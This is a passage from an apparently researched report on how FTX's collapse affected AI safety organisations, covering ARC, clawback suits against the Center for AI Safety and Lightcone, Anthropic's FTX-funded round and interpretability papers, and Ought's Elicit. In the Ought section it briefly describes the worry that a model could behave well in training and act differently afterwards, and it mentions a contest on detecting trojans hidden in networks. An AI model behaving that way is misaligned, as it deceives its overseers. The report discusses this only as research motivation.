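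A smaller delay could still have gone unnoticed. ARC might have hired one or two more people in early 2023 if it had kept the FTX money, and there is no public hiring plan to compare with what happened. ARC spent less than a third of its income in 2022, which suggests it was short of suitable staff more than money. But some of that income probably arrived late in the year, leaving little time to spend it.

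### Whether FTX paid for evaluations

ARC didn't say in its statement what the FTX grant was for. The grant was large enough to rank third among the AI grants on the July 2022 copy of the Future Fund's list, but it isn't among the ten largest shown there. The Foundation may have made it after July or may never have published it, and there is no public description of it. The Future Fund was willing to pay for evaluations, since it backed the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse, but that doesn't show what it wanted from ARC.

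The purpose of FTX's grant might not show whether it supported the evaluations, because money given for one project can free up money for another. No known grant was specifically for ARC's evaluations until spring 2023, so ARC must have paid for the GPT-4 tests mostly from its general funds, which included FTX's money until November 2022. ARC might have spent up to $600,000 of that money. Some of it could have gone to the evaluations team's salaries, or all of it could have gone to theoretical research.

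The FTX grant could also have helped ARC even if ARC spent little of it. An organisation with an extra $1.25 million in the bank can more confidently promise a new employee a year's salary, and ARC was starting a second team the year it got the grant. The team's later success doesn't rule out this early effect. However, Open Philanthropy had supported ARC since March 2022 and Tallinn was to give it almost $2.2 million that year, so its founders probably had other ways to pay for a small team.

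### Why ARC was an easy case

ARC absorbed the loss because it had several backers who already knew it. Its founder and the head of its evaluations team had both worked at OpenAI, and it was seeking money for model evaluations, which AI companies had started to let it do. A student on a six-month regrant had none of these advantages. ARC's case supports the prediction that established groups would survive, but it is weak evidence about the many people who received about $100,000 or less.

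ARC still relied on a few large donors, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn provided most of the money in the table above. If they had also stopped giving, the evaluations team, whose costs were about to grow several times over, would have needed other funders, perhaps the AI companies whose models it was testing. Relying on those companies would have been a problem for an independent evaluator even if they had covered all its costs.

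The surge of interest in AI may also have helped, because the evaluations team got its largest grant soon after GPT-4's release, and its own tests were part of the news about the model. Neither the Future Fund's staff in early 2022 nor anyone who offered to fill ARC's funding gap that November could have known how much attention these evaluations would get in early 2023.

ARC also chose to give up the money before the estate had recovered anything from the organization. Grantees with weaker finances had more reason to keep their grants, or had already spent them, so the groups that returned money early were probably those that could most easily replace it.

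## The Center for AI Safety and Lightcone Infrastructure: grants the bankruptcy estate pursued

ARC gave back its FTX money by choice, but two AI safety organisations that had received larger sums ended up dealing with the estate's lawyers. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI, had received at least $6.5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a sister site for alignment researchers, had received about $4 million. FTX had paid both before it failed in November 2022, so neither lost its whole budget overnight. But the estate might ask for the money back, and they couldn't predict when or how much.

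### How a clawback works

When an American company goes bankrupt, its estate can sue to recover some of the payments the company made beforehand. This is meant to stop a failing company from paying favored recipients and leaving nothing for everyone else it owes.

The preference rule covers payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing, which for FTX began on 13 August 2022. The estate can recover a payment that settled an existing debt if the company was insolvent and the recipient received more than they would have as a creditor in the bankruptcy. The rule fits gifts poorly because a donor usually doesn't owe the money, although press coverage of the grants often mentions the 90 days. The estate could try to use the rule to recover an instalment of a promised grant, but it would have to show that the promise had created a debt.

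The fraudulent-transfer rule is much more dangerous for a charity. It goes back two years, to November 2020, so it covers every grant the Future Fund paid. State laws often let an estate go back about four years. Despite the name, the recipient doesn't need to have done anything wrong. The estate can win by showing that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving intent if it shows that the company was insolvent and got much less than fair value in return. A gift brings the donor nothing of equal value, so this second claim depends mostly on whether the company was already insolvent when it paid.

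Suppose a charity received $100,000 from an FTX company in April 2022 and spent it all on salaries by July. The payment falls outside the 90 days but inside the two years. If the estate can prove that the company was insolvent in April, the charity must repay the $100,000 from whatever money it has now, including other people's donations. Having spent the money on good work isn't a defence, although it may help in a negotiation.

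Recipients can keep a payment if they took it in good faith and gave the company something of equal value. This protects a caterer or a landlord, but a charity gives its donor little of monetary value in return. A 1998 act of Congress protects ordinary donations to charities, in most cases up to 15% of the donor's income for the year. But it covers only donations by individuals, and FTX's grants came from companies and a foundation. It also doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors, which an estate will usually allege after a fraud.

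Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks Congress should have extended the 1998 act to companies and foundations. He notes that several judges called for changes to the law after ruling against non-profits in cases that seemed unfair even to them. One commenter replied that business owners who expected their company to fail would then have every reason to give the remaining money to a favourite cause, and that a charity at least gets some of its work done with the money, while the victims of the fraud get nothing. The reply is persuasive in FTX's case, because the Future Fund committed $132 million in its first four months. The commenter also suggested a compromise, giving large gifts strong protection only if the donor company had passed a proper audit.

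### When the demands began

After FTX failed, the estate took months to ask for any money back. On 5 February 2023 it publicly asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. It didn't mention the Future Fund.

In April 2023, Mark Felger, a lawyer at Cozen O'Connor, said that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter, and many planned to "sit tight" (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). Felger noted that the estate had two years from the bankruptcy, until November 2024, to file claims.

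New funding stopped in November 2022. Recipients who already had their grants, including students who feared having to repay theirs, waited a long time to learn whether the estate would pursue them. The estate's senior lawyers reportedly charged around $2,000 an hour, so it had little reason to fight over a $20,000 grant but good reason to pursue one of several million dollars.

### The Center for AI Safety

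FTX paid the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million between May and September 2022. That was more than ARC's income for the year and probably more than half of the centre's own, since the centre would otherwise have had to raise at least $6.5 million from other donors that year.

These payments might also include the staff-chosen AI grant of about $5 million that is missing from the Future Fund's public list. The amount and timing would fit, but neither side has confirmed it.

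Open Philanthropy gave the centre about $4 million in April 2023, replacing a little over 60% of what FTX had paid. On 30 May the centre published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement got worldwide coverage and is still the centre's best-known work.

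Five months later, on 25 October 2023, the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena the centre, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). It wanted details of the payments and any contracts, as part of its investigation into money that had left FTX before the bankruptcy. The request was not yet a claim for repayment. An estate can ask for documents before deciding whether a lawsuit would be worth the cost.

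Neither side seems to have announced how the matter ended. The estate had until November 2024 to sue, so by then it must have sued, settled, agreed to extend the deadline, or given up. Other charities that settled paid between about 40% and all of what they had received. At those rates the centre would have owed between about $2.6 million and $6.5 million.

The centre was still active well after the estate's request, and in 2024 its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. But its survival is weak evidence on whether its work depended on FTX. As far as anyone has reported, it never had to operate without the $6.5 million in 2022 or early 2023, and Open Philanthropy had given it another $4 million before the estate made its request. The centre lost a donor that might have given more, which was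 much less severe than losing a year's budget.

### What FTX paid Lightcone

Lightcone's case is far better documented because Habryka has discussed it openly. Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit known for workshops on clear thinking. CFAR received grants on Lightcone's behalf, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship that is common among small charities, so the estate directed its claims at CFAR as well.

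The estate demanded about $5 million, whereas Habryka puts the grants at about $4 million. The difference is a $1 million deposit that FTX put up in 2022, when Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley. The deposit was held by an escrow company, a neutral firm that holds money during a sale. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and the deposit was due to go back to FTX just as FTX collapsed. The escrow company tried to reach North Dimension, an FTX group company, without success. Habryka said in 2024 that the escrow company still held the money and that Lightcone had never owned it. He said he had tried to put the estate in touch with the escrow company and didn't know why nobody had collected the money.

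The estate's complaint listed six payments between 3 March and 3 October 2022. The three made from 18 August onwards fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy, and all six fell within the two years that the fraudulent-transfer rule covers.

The two sides also disagree about what the money paid for. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports the estate's claim that the full $5 million helped to buy the hotel. Habryka says almost all the grant money went to programmes that FTX wanted to support, namely LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a shared office in Berkeley. Jaan Tallinn, who also gave millions to ARC, lent the $16.5 million for the hotel.

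Habryka is probably right about where the grants went, but the estate's version has some basis. Grants that covered Lightcone's running costs left it freer to spend its other income on the hotel, and it did put part of its 2022 income into the renovation. Without the hotel, Lightcone would have had much more cash in early 2023.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Lightcone couldn't easily have done what ARC did, because it had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts when the fraud came to light. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

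The estate tried to contact Lightcone during 2023, and Habryka did not answer at least some of its messages. He spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and practically all of them told him not to reply while it was unclear whether the estate could settle such claims. He later called that advice "kind of a mistake". Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in cash and other assets. The offer was about 17.5% of the $4 million. The estate rejected it and, by Habryka's account, made no counter-offer.

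The estate sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the basis as the recovery of fraudulent transfers. The plaintiffs were five FTX companies. The defendants were the company that holds the hotel, the Center for Applied Rationality, the FTX Foundation, and a separate non-profit called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. Habryka had set up that non-profit to house future projects but had never used it beyond opening a bank account and depositing $50.

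Lightcone settled within about seven months, for $1.7 million. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2024, it described this as about half of what FTX had given it, though the share is closer to 43% if the grants came to exactly $4 million. Legal fees came to another 15% of the grants, or very roughly $550,000. Together, the settlement and legal fees cost Lightcone around $2.25 million, about three-quarters of what it spends in a year.

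Its first offer had been $1 million lower. Tallinn and the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid the full $1.7 million. The outcome fits the warning Open Philanthropy got in 2022 about creditors who know that a rich funder will pay. However, nothing public shows whether the estate knew about Tallinn's money when it agreed to the terms.

Most of the $1.7 million was an advance from Tallinn, Lightcone's largest donor, on far easier terms than the debt to FTX's creditors that it replaced. Tallinn expects to pay only half of any future grant that his fund's recommenders award to Lightcone, until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million. The other $410,000 or so was a gift. Lightcone must win $2.58 million in awards to clear the advance.

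### What other charities paid

The estate also dealt with many other charities, on widely differing terms. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several large effective altruism projects, returned everything it had received from FTX in 2022. *Habryka's quick takes* puts the US arm's share at $22.5 million and guesses that Open Philanthropy was covering it. Effective Ventures said that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute. If Habryka's guess is right, Open Philanthropy paid for this settlement after refusing to fund another charity's.

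The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement. The notice it posted for other grantees does not include the amount.

GiveWell got better terms on a $1.5 million grant that it had received through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and passed on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less their legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024. The deal also protected the recommended charities, since an estate can sometimes recover a payment from later recipients.

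| Charity | Received from FTX | Paid to the estate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (US arm) | $22.5M in 2022 | $22.5M | 100% |
| BERI | Not stated | All of it | 100% |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M, less costs | Just under 100% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4M | $1.7M | About 43% |
| GiveWell | $1.5M | $625,000 | 42% |

The law was the same for all five, so the differences in the share each repaid probably come from bargaining. Some charities preferred to give everything back. Lightcone couldn't have paid in full, and a court judgment for $4 million against an organisation with less than $1 million would have brought in little unless the estate went after the hotel, which already had a large mortgage. GiveWell's share is low partly because the New Ventures Fund was repaying the other half.

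In October 2024, around the time Lightcone was settling, FTX won court approval to repay its customers in full, as Kharif (2024) reported. That weakens the moral case for returning grants. ARC had made that case when customers looked likely to lose most of their savings. Some of it remains, because customers would get back only what their holdings were worth in dollars when FTX went bankrupt, and cryptocurrency prices had risen a lot since then.

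The deadline for new fraudulent-transfer claims passed the following month. Since then the estate has been able to pursue only suits it had already filed and claims where the other side had agreed to extend the deadline. It doesn't seem to have announced a new action against an AI safety charity in 2025 or 2026.

### Lightcone after FTX

Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the $8 million included renovation work that was due to end. Excluding the hotel, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, so the smaller budget was roughly a return to normal.

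The main loss was the shared office, which opened in August 2021 as a workplace for people in AI safety and related fields. It cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, and Lightcone closed it at the end of March 2023. The announcement, reposted by Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a reason other than a lack of money. The team had planned to move the office into the hotel, but decided to make a "clean break" so that it could step back and rethink its relationships. Habryka had also become much warier of building a community that dishonest people could exploit, partly because of FTX. Both the lack of money and this change in outlook trace back to the collapse, so more funding might not have kept the office open.

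FTX never paid for the hotel directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, so Habryka never planned for the hotel to cover its costs. He now runs it as Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and research programmes, and losing FTX as a donor pushed Lightcone to charge properly for it. Lighthaven earned about $1.8 million in 2024 against costs of $2.6 million, including $1 million of interest on the loan. In 2025 it earned about $3.2 million against costs of $3.6 million. Of everything Lightcone has, Lighthaven is arguably what most owes its existence to FTX, though more to its encouragement than its money.

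LessWrong kept running throughout. Its traffic peaked in 2023, largely because of ChatGPT, then fell, and almost doubled in 2025. The core team stayed at around seven people. The lawsuit took up the team's time, and Habryka wrote that he had spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence. He had also planned to start a research institute modelled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He put that off because an organisation in a lawsuit with FTX was a poor place to start one.

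Lightcone's fundraising also got harder for reasons other than FTX. Before the collapse, it had three big funders: the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures later stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka blamed concern for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation and a decision to stop paying for "rationality community building". An Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed in a comment that Good Ventures had stopped funding that broad area, but still thought Lightcone was among the best options for many donors who shared its goals.

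Habryka estimated, "extremely roughly", that Lightcone had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding and that the repayments to Tallinn would take another sixth. On those figures, the loss of the Future Fund and the cost of the settlement together accounted for half of Lightcone's 2022 funding, and the loss of Good Ventures' funding accounted for a third. Good Ventures might have been less careful about its reputation without the scandal, but that is a guess.

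New donors filled part of the gap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who also made his fortune in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when the appeal in late 2024 asked the public for $3 million, and donations over the next year came to roughly the amount requested. But in December 2025 Lightcone wrote that it needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to shut down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

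Tallinn lent the money for the hotel, paid for the settlement, and is the main donor behind the one large fund that still supports Lightcone. When Lightcone couldn't make its $1 million interest payment on time in November 2024, it negotiated a delay until March, which an ordinary bank might have been less willing to grant.

### A sudden stop and a late bill

Lightcone Infrastructure did not know how much FTX money the estate would ask it to return. In mid-2023 it thought it might fairly owe about $1.5 million and that the estate might ask for as much as $4 million. In an appeal that summer, it called funding "quite tight" and sought between $3 million and $6 million. Most of that range came from uncertainty about the estate's demand. Projects whose promised grants never arrived, by contrast, knew within days what they had lost. They could apply to Open Philanthropy's programme for FTX grantees,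 and donors could see what their money would fund because the work had not yet been done.

One reader warned Habryka that discussing the risk in public might encourage someone to sue. He had considered that and consulted the Center for Applied Rationality before deciding to be open. Another reader was grateful for the disclosure, which mattered to donors because money given to Lightcone in 2023 might go to FTX's creditors instead.

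Raising money to pay a late bill is also harder, because settling a claim funds no new research and can look like a reward for having taken the wrong donor's money. The argument for paying is that it preserves the organisation's future work, and a funder will only accept this argument if they already value the organisation highly. Lightcone had one such funder. Without one, a charity of its size would probably have had to sell its assets or close.

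Financially, Lightcone did better than a project to which FTX had promised the same amount and paid nothing. It received about $4 million, did the work, and eventually paid out about $2.25 million, which left it about $1.75 million ahead. It also had until late 2024 to find the money, and by then interest in AI safety had grown greatly.

The delay makes these cases awkward evidence of how much the field depended on FTX. Most of the work the grants paid for had already happened, so the clawbacks can't show whether it would have happened without the grants. They do show how much strain an organisation can take afterwards, but that strain appeared slowly. In the summer of 2023, both organisations would have looked like survivors, because the estate hadn't yet filed its request about the Center for AI Safety and wouldn't sue Lightcone for almost another year.

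## Interpretability research: Anthropic's investment and the small grants

The FTX estate sued Lightcone over about $4 million in May 2024. Five weeks earlier, it had closed the sale of most of the Anthropic stake that FTX had bought for $500 million, and it released its claims against Anthropic as part of the deal. Anthropic had received more than a hundred times as much FTX money as Lightcone and repaid none of it.

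Some of that money paid for interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what the billions of numbers it learns in training do. Anthropic had one of the best-known interpretability teams. Other interpretability researchers may have received FTX money through the Future Fund's small grants, but those are much harder to trace.

### The $580 million round

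Anthropic announced its Series B, its second major funding round, on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Bankman-Fried led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit.

FTX's $500 million was about 86% of the round. The share could be slightly higher, because it isn't clear whether the $500 million includes the money invested by Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and Singh, an FTX executive. Some accounts, including one from the American Bankruptcy Institute, date the investment to 2021. That is probably a mistake, since Anthropic's only round that year raised $124 million.

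Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time, so it raised roughly $14.5 million per employee. It planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Only a small part can have gone to safety researchers. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Anthropic had between 10 and 40 people working on safety, who cost $6 million to $32 million a year including salaries and other expenses. The top of that range is only about 6% of FTX's investment, but it is comparable to the $20 million that the Future Fund had given to the whole field of AI by June 2022.

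### Why Anthropic kept the money

The claim that an insolvent company had paid out money and got too little for it worked well against charities. It was much weaker against Anthropic, because FTX got shares for its $500 million, whereas Lightcone had given FTX nothing that the estate could sell. Insolvency looks easy to show, since internal documents suggest that the exchange already had a cash deficit of more than $10 billion in March 2022, the month before Anthropic announced the round.

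Even if the estate could have undone the deal, it would have had to return the shares to get its $500 million back. By early 2024 the shares were worth well over twice that.

People who gave FTX shares in exchange for its money weren't always safe from lawsuits. FTX had also bought Embed, a company that provided the systems behind share-trading apps, and after the bankruptcy the highest final bid for it was $1 million. The estate sued Embed's founder and other former shareholders for about $292 million. It also sued for $323.5 million over FTX's purchase of a European business, and for $700 million that had gone to a venture capital firm. In each case the estate thought FTX had paid far too much. Anthropic's lawyers might have had a much harder time if the company's value had collapsed in 2023.

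The form of a Future Fund payment mattered when the FTX estate tried to recover the money. Most entries on the fund's list are grants, but a few are investments, and the largest of these was $10 million for Helix Nano, which was developing a Covid vaccine. FTX held a note, a loan that could turn into shares, and in January 2024 the estate sold it to other investors for about $5 million, with up to $3 million more to follow. The estate therefore recovered at least half of the money without asking Helix Nano to repay it. That is a slightly larger share than it got from Lightcone, which had to find the money itself.

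### How the estate sold its shares

On 2 February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell its stake, which ABI put at about 7.8% of Anthropic. Some customers objected, fearing they would lose their rights. According to Coinlive, the two sides settled by adding wording about creditors' rights to the order. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, compared the sale to "putting the money in the bank", apparently meaning that it would turn the shares into cash without deciding who got the cash. The judge approved the sale procedures at a hearing on 22 February.

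In March the estate agreed to sell 29.5 million shares for $884 million, or $30 each. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the largest buyer was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, which took about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. It paid almost as much for a little over a third of FTX's stake as FTX had paid for all of it. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares.

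The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares at the same price for just over $452 million, Lazurek (2024) reported on 2 June in *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic Shares for $450 Million*. The venture capital firm G Squared bought nearly a third of them.

The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. That was about a tenth of the $12.8 billion in cash that the estate expected to have when its repayment plan took effect, and about ten times the total value of all the grants and investments the Future Fund had made by June 2022. The rise in Anthropic's price therefore did far more for FTX's customers than recovering every grant could have. The estate still pursued charities, and it sued Lightcone after closing the first and larger sale.

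### What the interpretability team published

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, led its interpretability research after doing similar work at Google and then OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his OpenAI colleagues argued that researchers could find meaningful parts inside networks that recognise images. They described, for example, how a network builds a car detector out of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and called such groups of connected parts circuits.

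At Anthropic, the team applied the same approach to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) examined very small models with no more than two layers. It described a component called an induction head, which looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same thing will follow it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) gave evidence that these components account for much of larger models' ability to pick up patterns from the text they are given. Both papers came out before the Series B, and Anthropic cited their findings in its funding announcement.

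*Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September 2022, two months before FTX failed. Researchers had long noticed that an artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. The team trained tiny networks on artificial data and showed that they could store more features than they had neurons by letting the features overlap. This worked best when the features rarely occurred together, because they then seldom interfered with each other.

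That result suggested a way to separate the features again. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity using many features, with only a few active at once. They tested it on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and extracted up to 34 million features. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

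Thirteen months passed between *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, and FTX collapsed early in that period. The collapse probably didn't cause the delay, since Anthropic already had the money and its interpretability team published shorter papers in January and March 2023.

### How much credit the round deserves

FTX did not start this research. Olah had set its direction before Anthropic existed, and the team published its first two major papers on language models before the Series B. Anthropic also had committed investors without FTX, since Tallinn had led the 2021 round, which McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also joined.

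The superposition paper doesn't seem to have needed much of FTX's money either. Its networks were small enough to train cheaply, and the main cost was probably a few researchers' salaries. The same is partly true of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which needed a good deal of computing for its autoencoders but studied a tiny model.

The 2024 paper is the best case for crediting FTX. It required a large commercial model and a lot of computing power, so a university group couldn't have done it. But by then FTX was one of several large investors. Amazon had said in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion, and Google had agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion, on top of an earlier investment. FTX's money mattered more in the year or so before those deals, when it let Anthropic train large models and grow into a company that Amazon and Google wanted to back.

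Other investors might have paid for that growth in April 2022, but probably not on the same scale. ChatGPT would not be released for another seven months, and Anthropic had no product. Cohere, another young language-model company, raised $125 million that February, and Inflection AI raised $225 million that spring. A similar round would have given Anthropic between a fifth and two-fifths of what it got. It could still have paid the interpretability team for years, but it would have had to train smaller models or raise more money sooner. The most likely effect of FTX's investment on interpretability was therefore that the team could study a large model earlier.

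Other researchers' work supports this conclusion. In December 2022, a month after the collapse, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the London company Conjecture published early results from using sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, about three weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. Without Anthropic's paper, the field would still have had the technique, though applied to smaller models and probably with less attention.

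Even these groups weren't fully independent of Anthropic or FTX. They drew on Anthropic's work on superposition, and Conjecture had listed Bankman-Fried among its early investors. McAleese puts Conjecture's total venture funding at $25 million, but Bankman-Fried's share isn't public.

The bankruptcy provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic needed FTX, because Anthropic had sold the shares and received the money months earlier. It lost only the chance that Bankman-Fried would invest again. An FTX collapse in March 2022, before the round closed, would have been a much better test.

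### The small grants

None of the 112 entries on the July 2022 copy of the Future Fund's list mentions interpretability. The closest is a $50,000 regrant for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Entrants had to work out whether a network contained a trojan, a hidden trigger that would suddenly change its behaviour. They could look inside the network or use other methods. The contest lost its funder but returned in 2023 with a version for language models.

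A $100,000 grant less closely related to interpretability paid for a contest for high school and college students on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem ARC had posed about how to get a model to report what it knows, even when that differs from what people want to hear. Some proposed solutions involve reading a model's internal workings, but the problem is broader than interpretability.

Interpretability could also be hidden behind vaguer descriptions. Five grants went to individuals for "AI safety" or "AI alignment" research with no topic given.

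| Recipient | Amount | What the grant was for |
|---|---|---|
| Claudia Shi, Columbia University | $100,000 | Research assistants over three years |
| David Xu | $50,000 | Six months of research |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Four months of salary and computing |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Three months of research |
| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | A summer of research in Berkeley |

These grants total about $259,000. Even if all of it had gone to interpretability, it would have been about one two-thousandth of what FTX paid for its Anthropic shares.

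At least two of the five later worked on interpretability. Shi was a lead author of *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which set out formal tests for whether the circuits that researchers report do what they are supposed to do. Kwa co-wrote *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which used an understanding of small models' internal workings to prove how accurate they were. He also joined METR. Both papers appeared well over a year after the bankruptcy, and Kwa's three months of funding would have run out long before his, so their FTX grants may have paid for other work.

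The list, which the FTX Future Fund described in June 2022 as its "public grants so far", also leaves out about 40 of the AI grants that the staff had counted. Apart from the staff-chosen grant of about $5 million, the missing grants total perhaps $1 million to $2 million, or $25,000 to $50,000 each. Some of these could have been for interpretability, because regrantors often funded one person for a few months and a newcomer can start on interpretability with a small model and a modest computer.

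The best way to find the people who received small grants would be to read the acknowledgements of interpretability papers from 2022 and 2023, where researchers normally thank their funders. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would miss anyone who lost their funding before they had anything to publish.

### Whether interpretability dipped after November 2022

Interpretability had a philanthropic funder before the Future Fund existed. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on several AI safety topics, and Olah wrote the interpretability part of the call. Open Philanthropy's pause on new grants in late 2022 probably delayed some applicants, but there is no separate count of interpretability applicants.

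McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists a $2.6 million grant for interpretability research from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI in November 2023, about a year after the collapse. EleutherAI, a non-profit lab that began as a group of volunteers, releases its language models for anyone to study, and Cunningham and colleagues had used them for their sparse autoencoders. The grant was ten times the size of the five individual grants put together, and probably larger than all the Future Fund's unlisted small AI grants combined. There is no sign that EleutherAI had lost FTX money, so the grant seems to have added to the field's funding rather than replaced what FTX had provided.

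Two other programmes also funded interpretability, among other topics. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, non-profits and individual researchers, with interpretability among the areas it wanted to fund. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Its call for proposals mentioned methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting" what models have learned.

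On this evidence, interpretability research as a whole did not decline. Anthropic's team kept publishing, researchers elsewhere developed the same method within a year, and more funding was available by the end of 2023. But interpretability is a poor test of whether AI safety depended on FTX, because its largest FTX-funded team had been paid before the grants stopped, and the known grants were tiny. The surge of interest after ChatGPT would also have hidden a small decline.

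There is too little evidence to say either way for individual researchers. Shi and Kwa are two people from a group of unknown size, and they are easy to trace only because they later published. In early 2023, a researcher whose regrant had ended could apply to Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, but OpenAI's programme and the EleutherAI grant were still most of a year away.

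## Ought and its research assistant Elicit

Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, studied how to split hard reasoning into steps that people can check. Its $5 million grant was the largest AI grant on the Future Fund's public list. Its research assistant, Elicit, finds and summarises scientific papers. In September 2023, ten months after FTX went bankrupt, most of Ought's staff moved to a new company that owned Elicit and had raised $9 million from investors. The non-profit has done very little since.

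### Why a safety lab built a product

Andreas Stuhlmüller ran Ought with Jungwon Byun, the chief operating officer. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and Owain Evans, another AI safety researcher, were on the board.

Developers usually train a language model end to end, adjusting the whole system until people rate its final answers highly. Ought's staff worried that a capable model could learn to behave well during training and act differently afterwards, because raters can't tell good behaviour from a convincing pretence. They wanted to split a question into parts, give each part to a smaller model, and avoid training the models together on the final result.

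If a researcher asks whether a medical trial was double-blind, the system could break this into narrower questions, such as whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. A small model would answer each one with a confidence level and the phrases it relied on, which a person can check in seconds. Ought's staff called this supervising the process instead of the outcome. Ought hoped to build systems from parts whose jobs were already known, whereas interpretability researchers start from a finished model.

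One sceptical reader objected that the small models could themselves have the wrong goals, and that a system of many good parts might still be very effective at something its users didn't want. Ought's staff accepted that they couldn't avoid end-to-end training completely, but argued that using less of it still helps because a small model with little memory has less room to conceal information.

Elicit was meant to show that this approach could compete with ordinary language models. If it could, other developers would adopt it whether or not they cared about safety, so Ought saw the product as part of its safety work.

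### What FTX paid

Longterm Wiki's *Unrestricted donation*, which lists Ought's grants, dates the FTX Future Fund's $5 million grant to May 2022. Ought almost certainly received all of it. Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, which summarizes the charity's tax return, reports $5,002,325 in donations for the year to February 2023. Donors' names are confidential, but if that figure includes the FTX grant, other donors gave a total of $2,325.

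Ought also received the money. Its cash rose by $2.0 million that year while it spent $3.1 million, so it must have taken in about $5.1 million. Intellispect lists no grants still owed to Ought at the end of February 2023. FTX had stopped paying anyone by mid-November, so the whole grant must have arrived before then.

Ought had received more from FTX than from all its earlier big donors combined. Open Philanthropy had given about $3.1 million between 2018 and early 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund nearly $800,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds about $60,000. Ought's income was uneven, according to figures from ProPublica's *Ought Inc* and, for the last year, Civic Intelligence.

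| Year to the end of February | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.81M | $0.55M | $0.29M |
| 2020 | $4.75M | $1.18M | $3.84M |
| 2021 | $1.78M | $1.17M | $4.43M |
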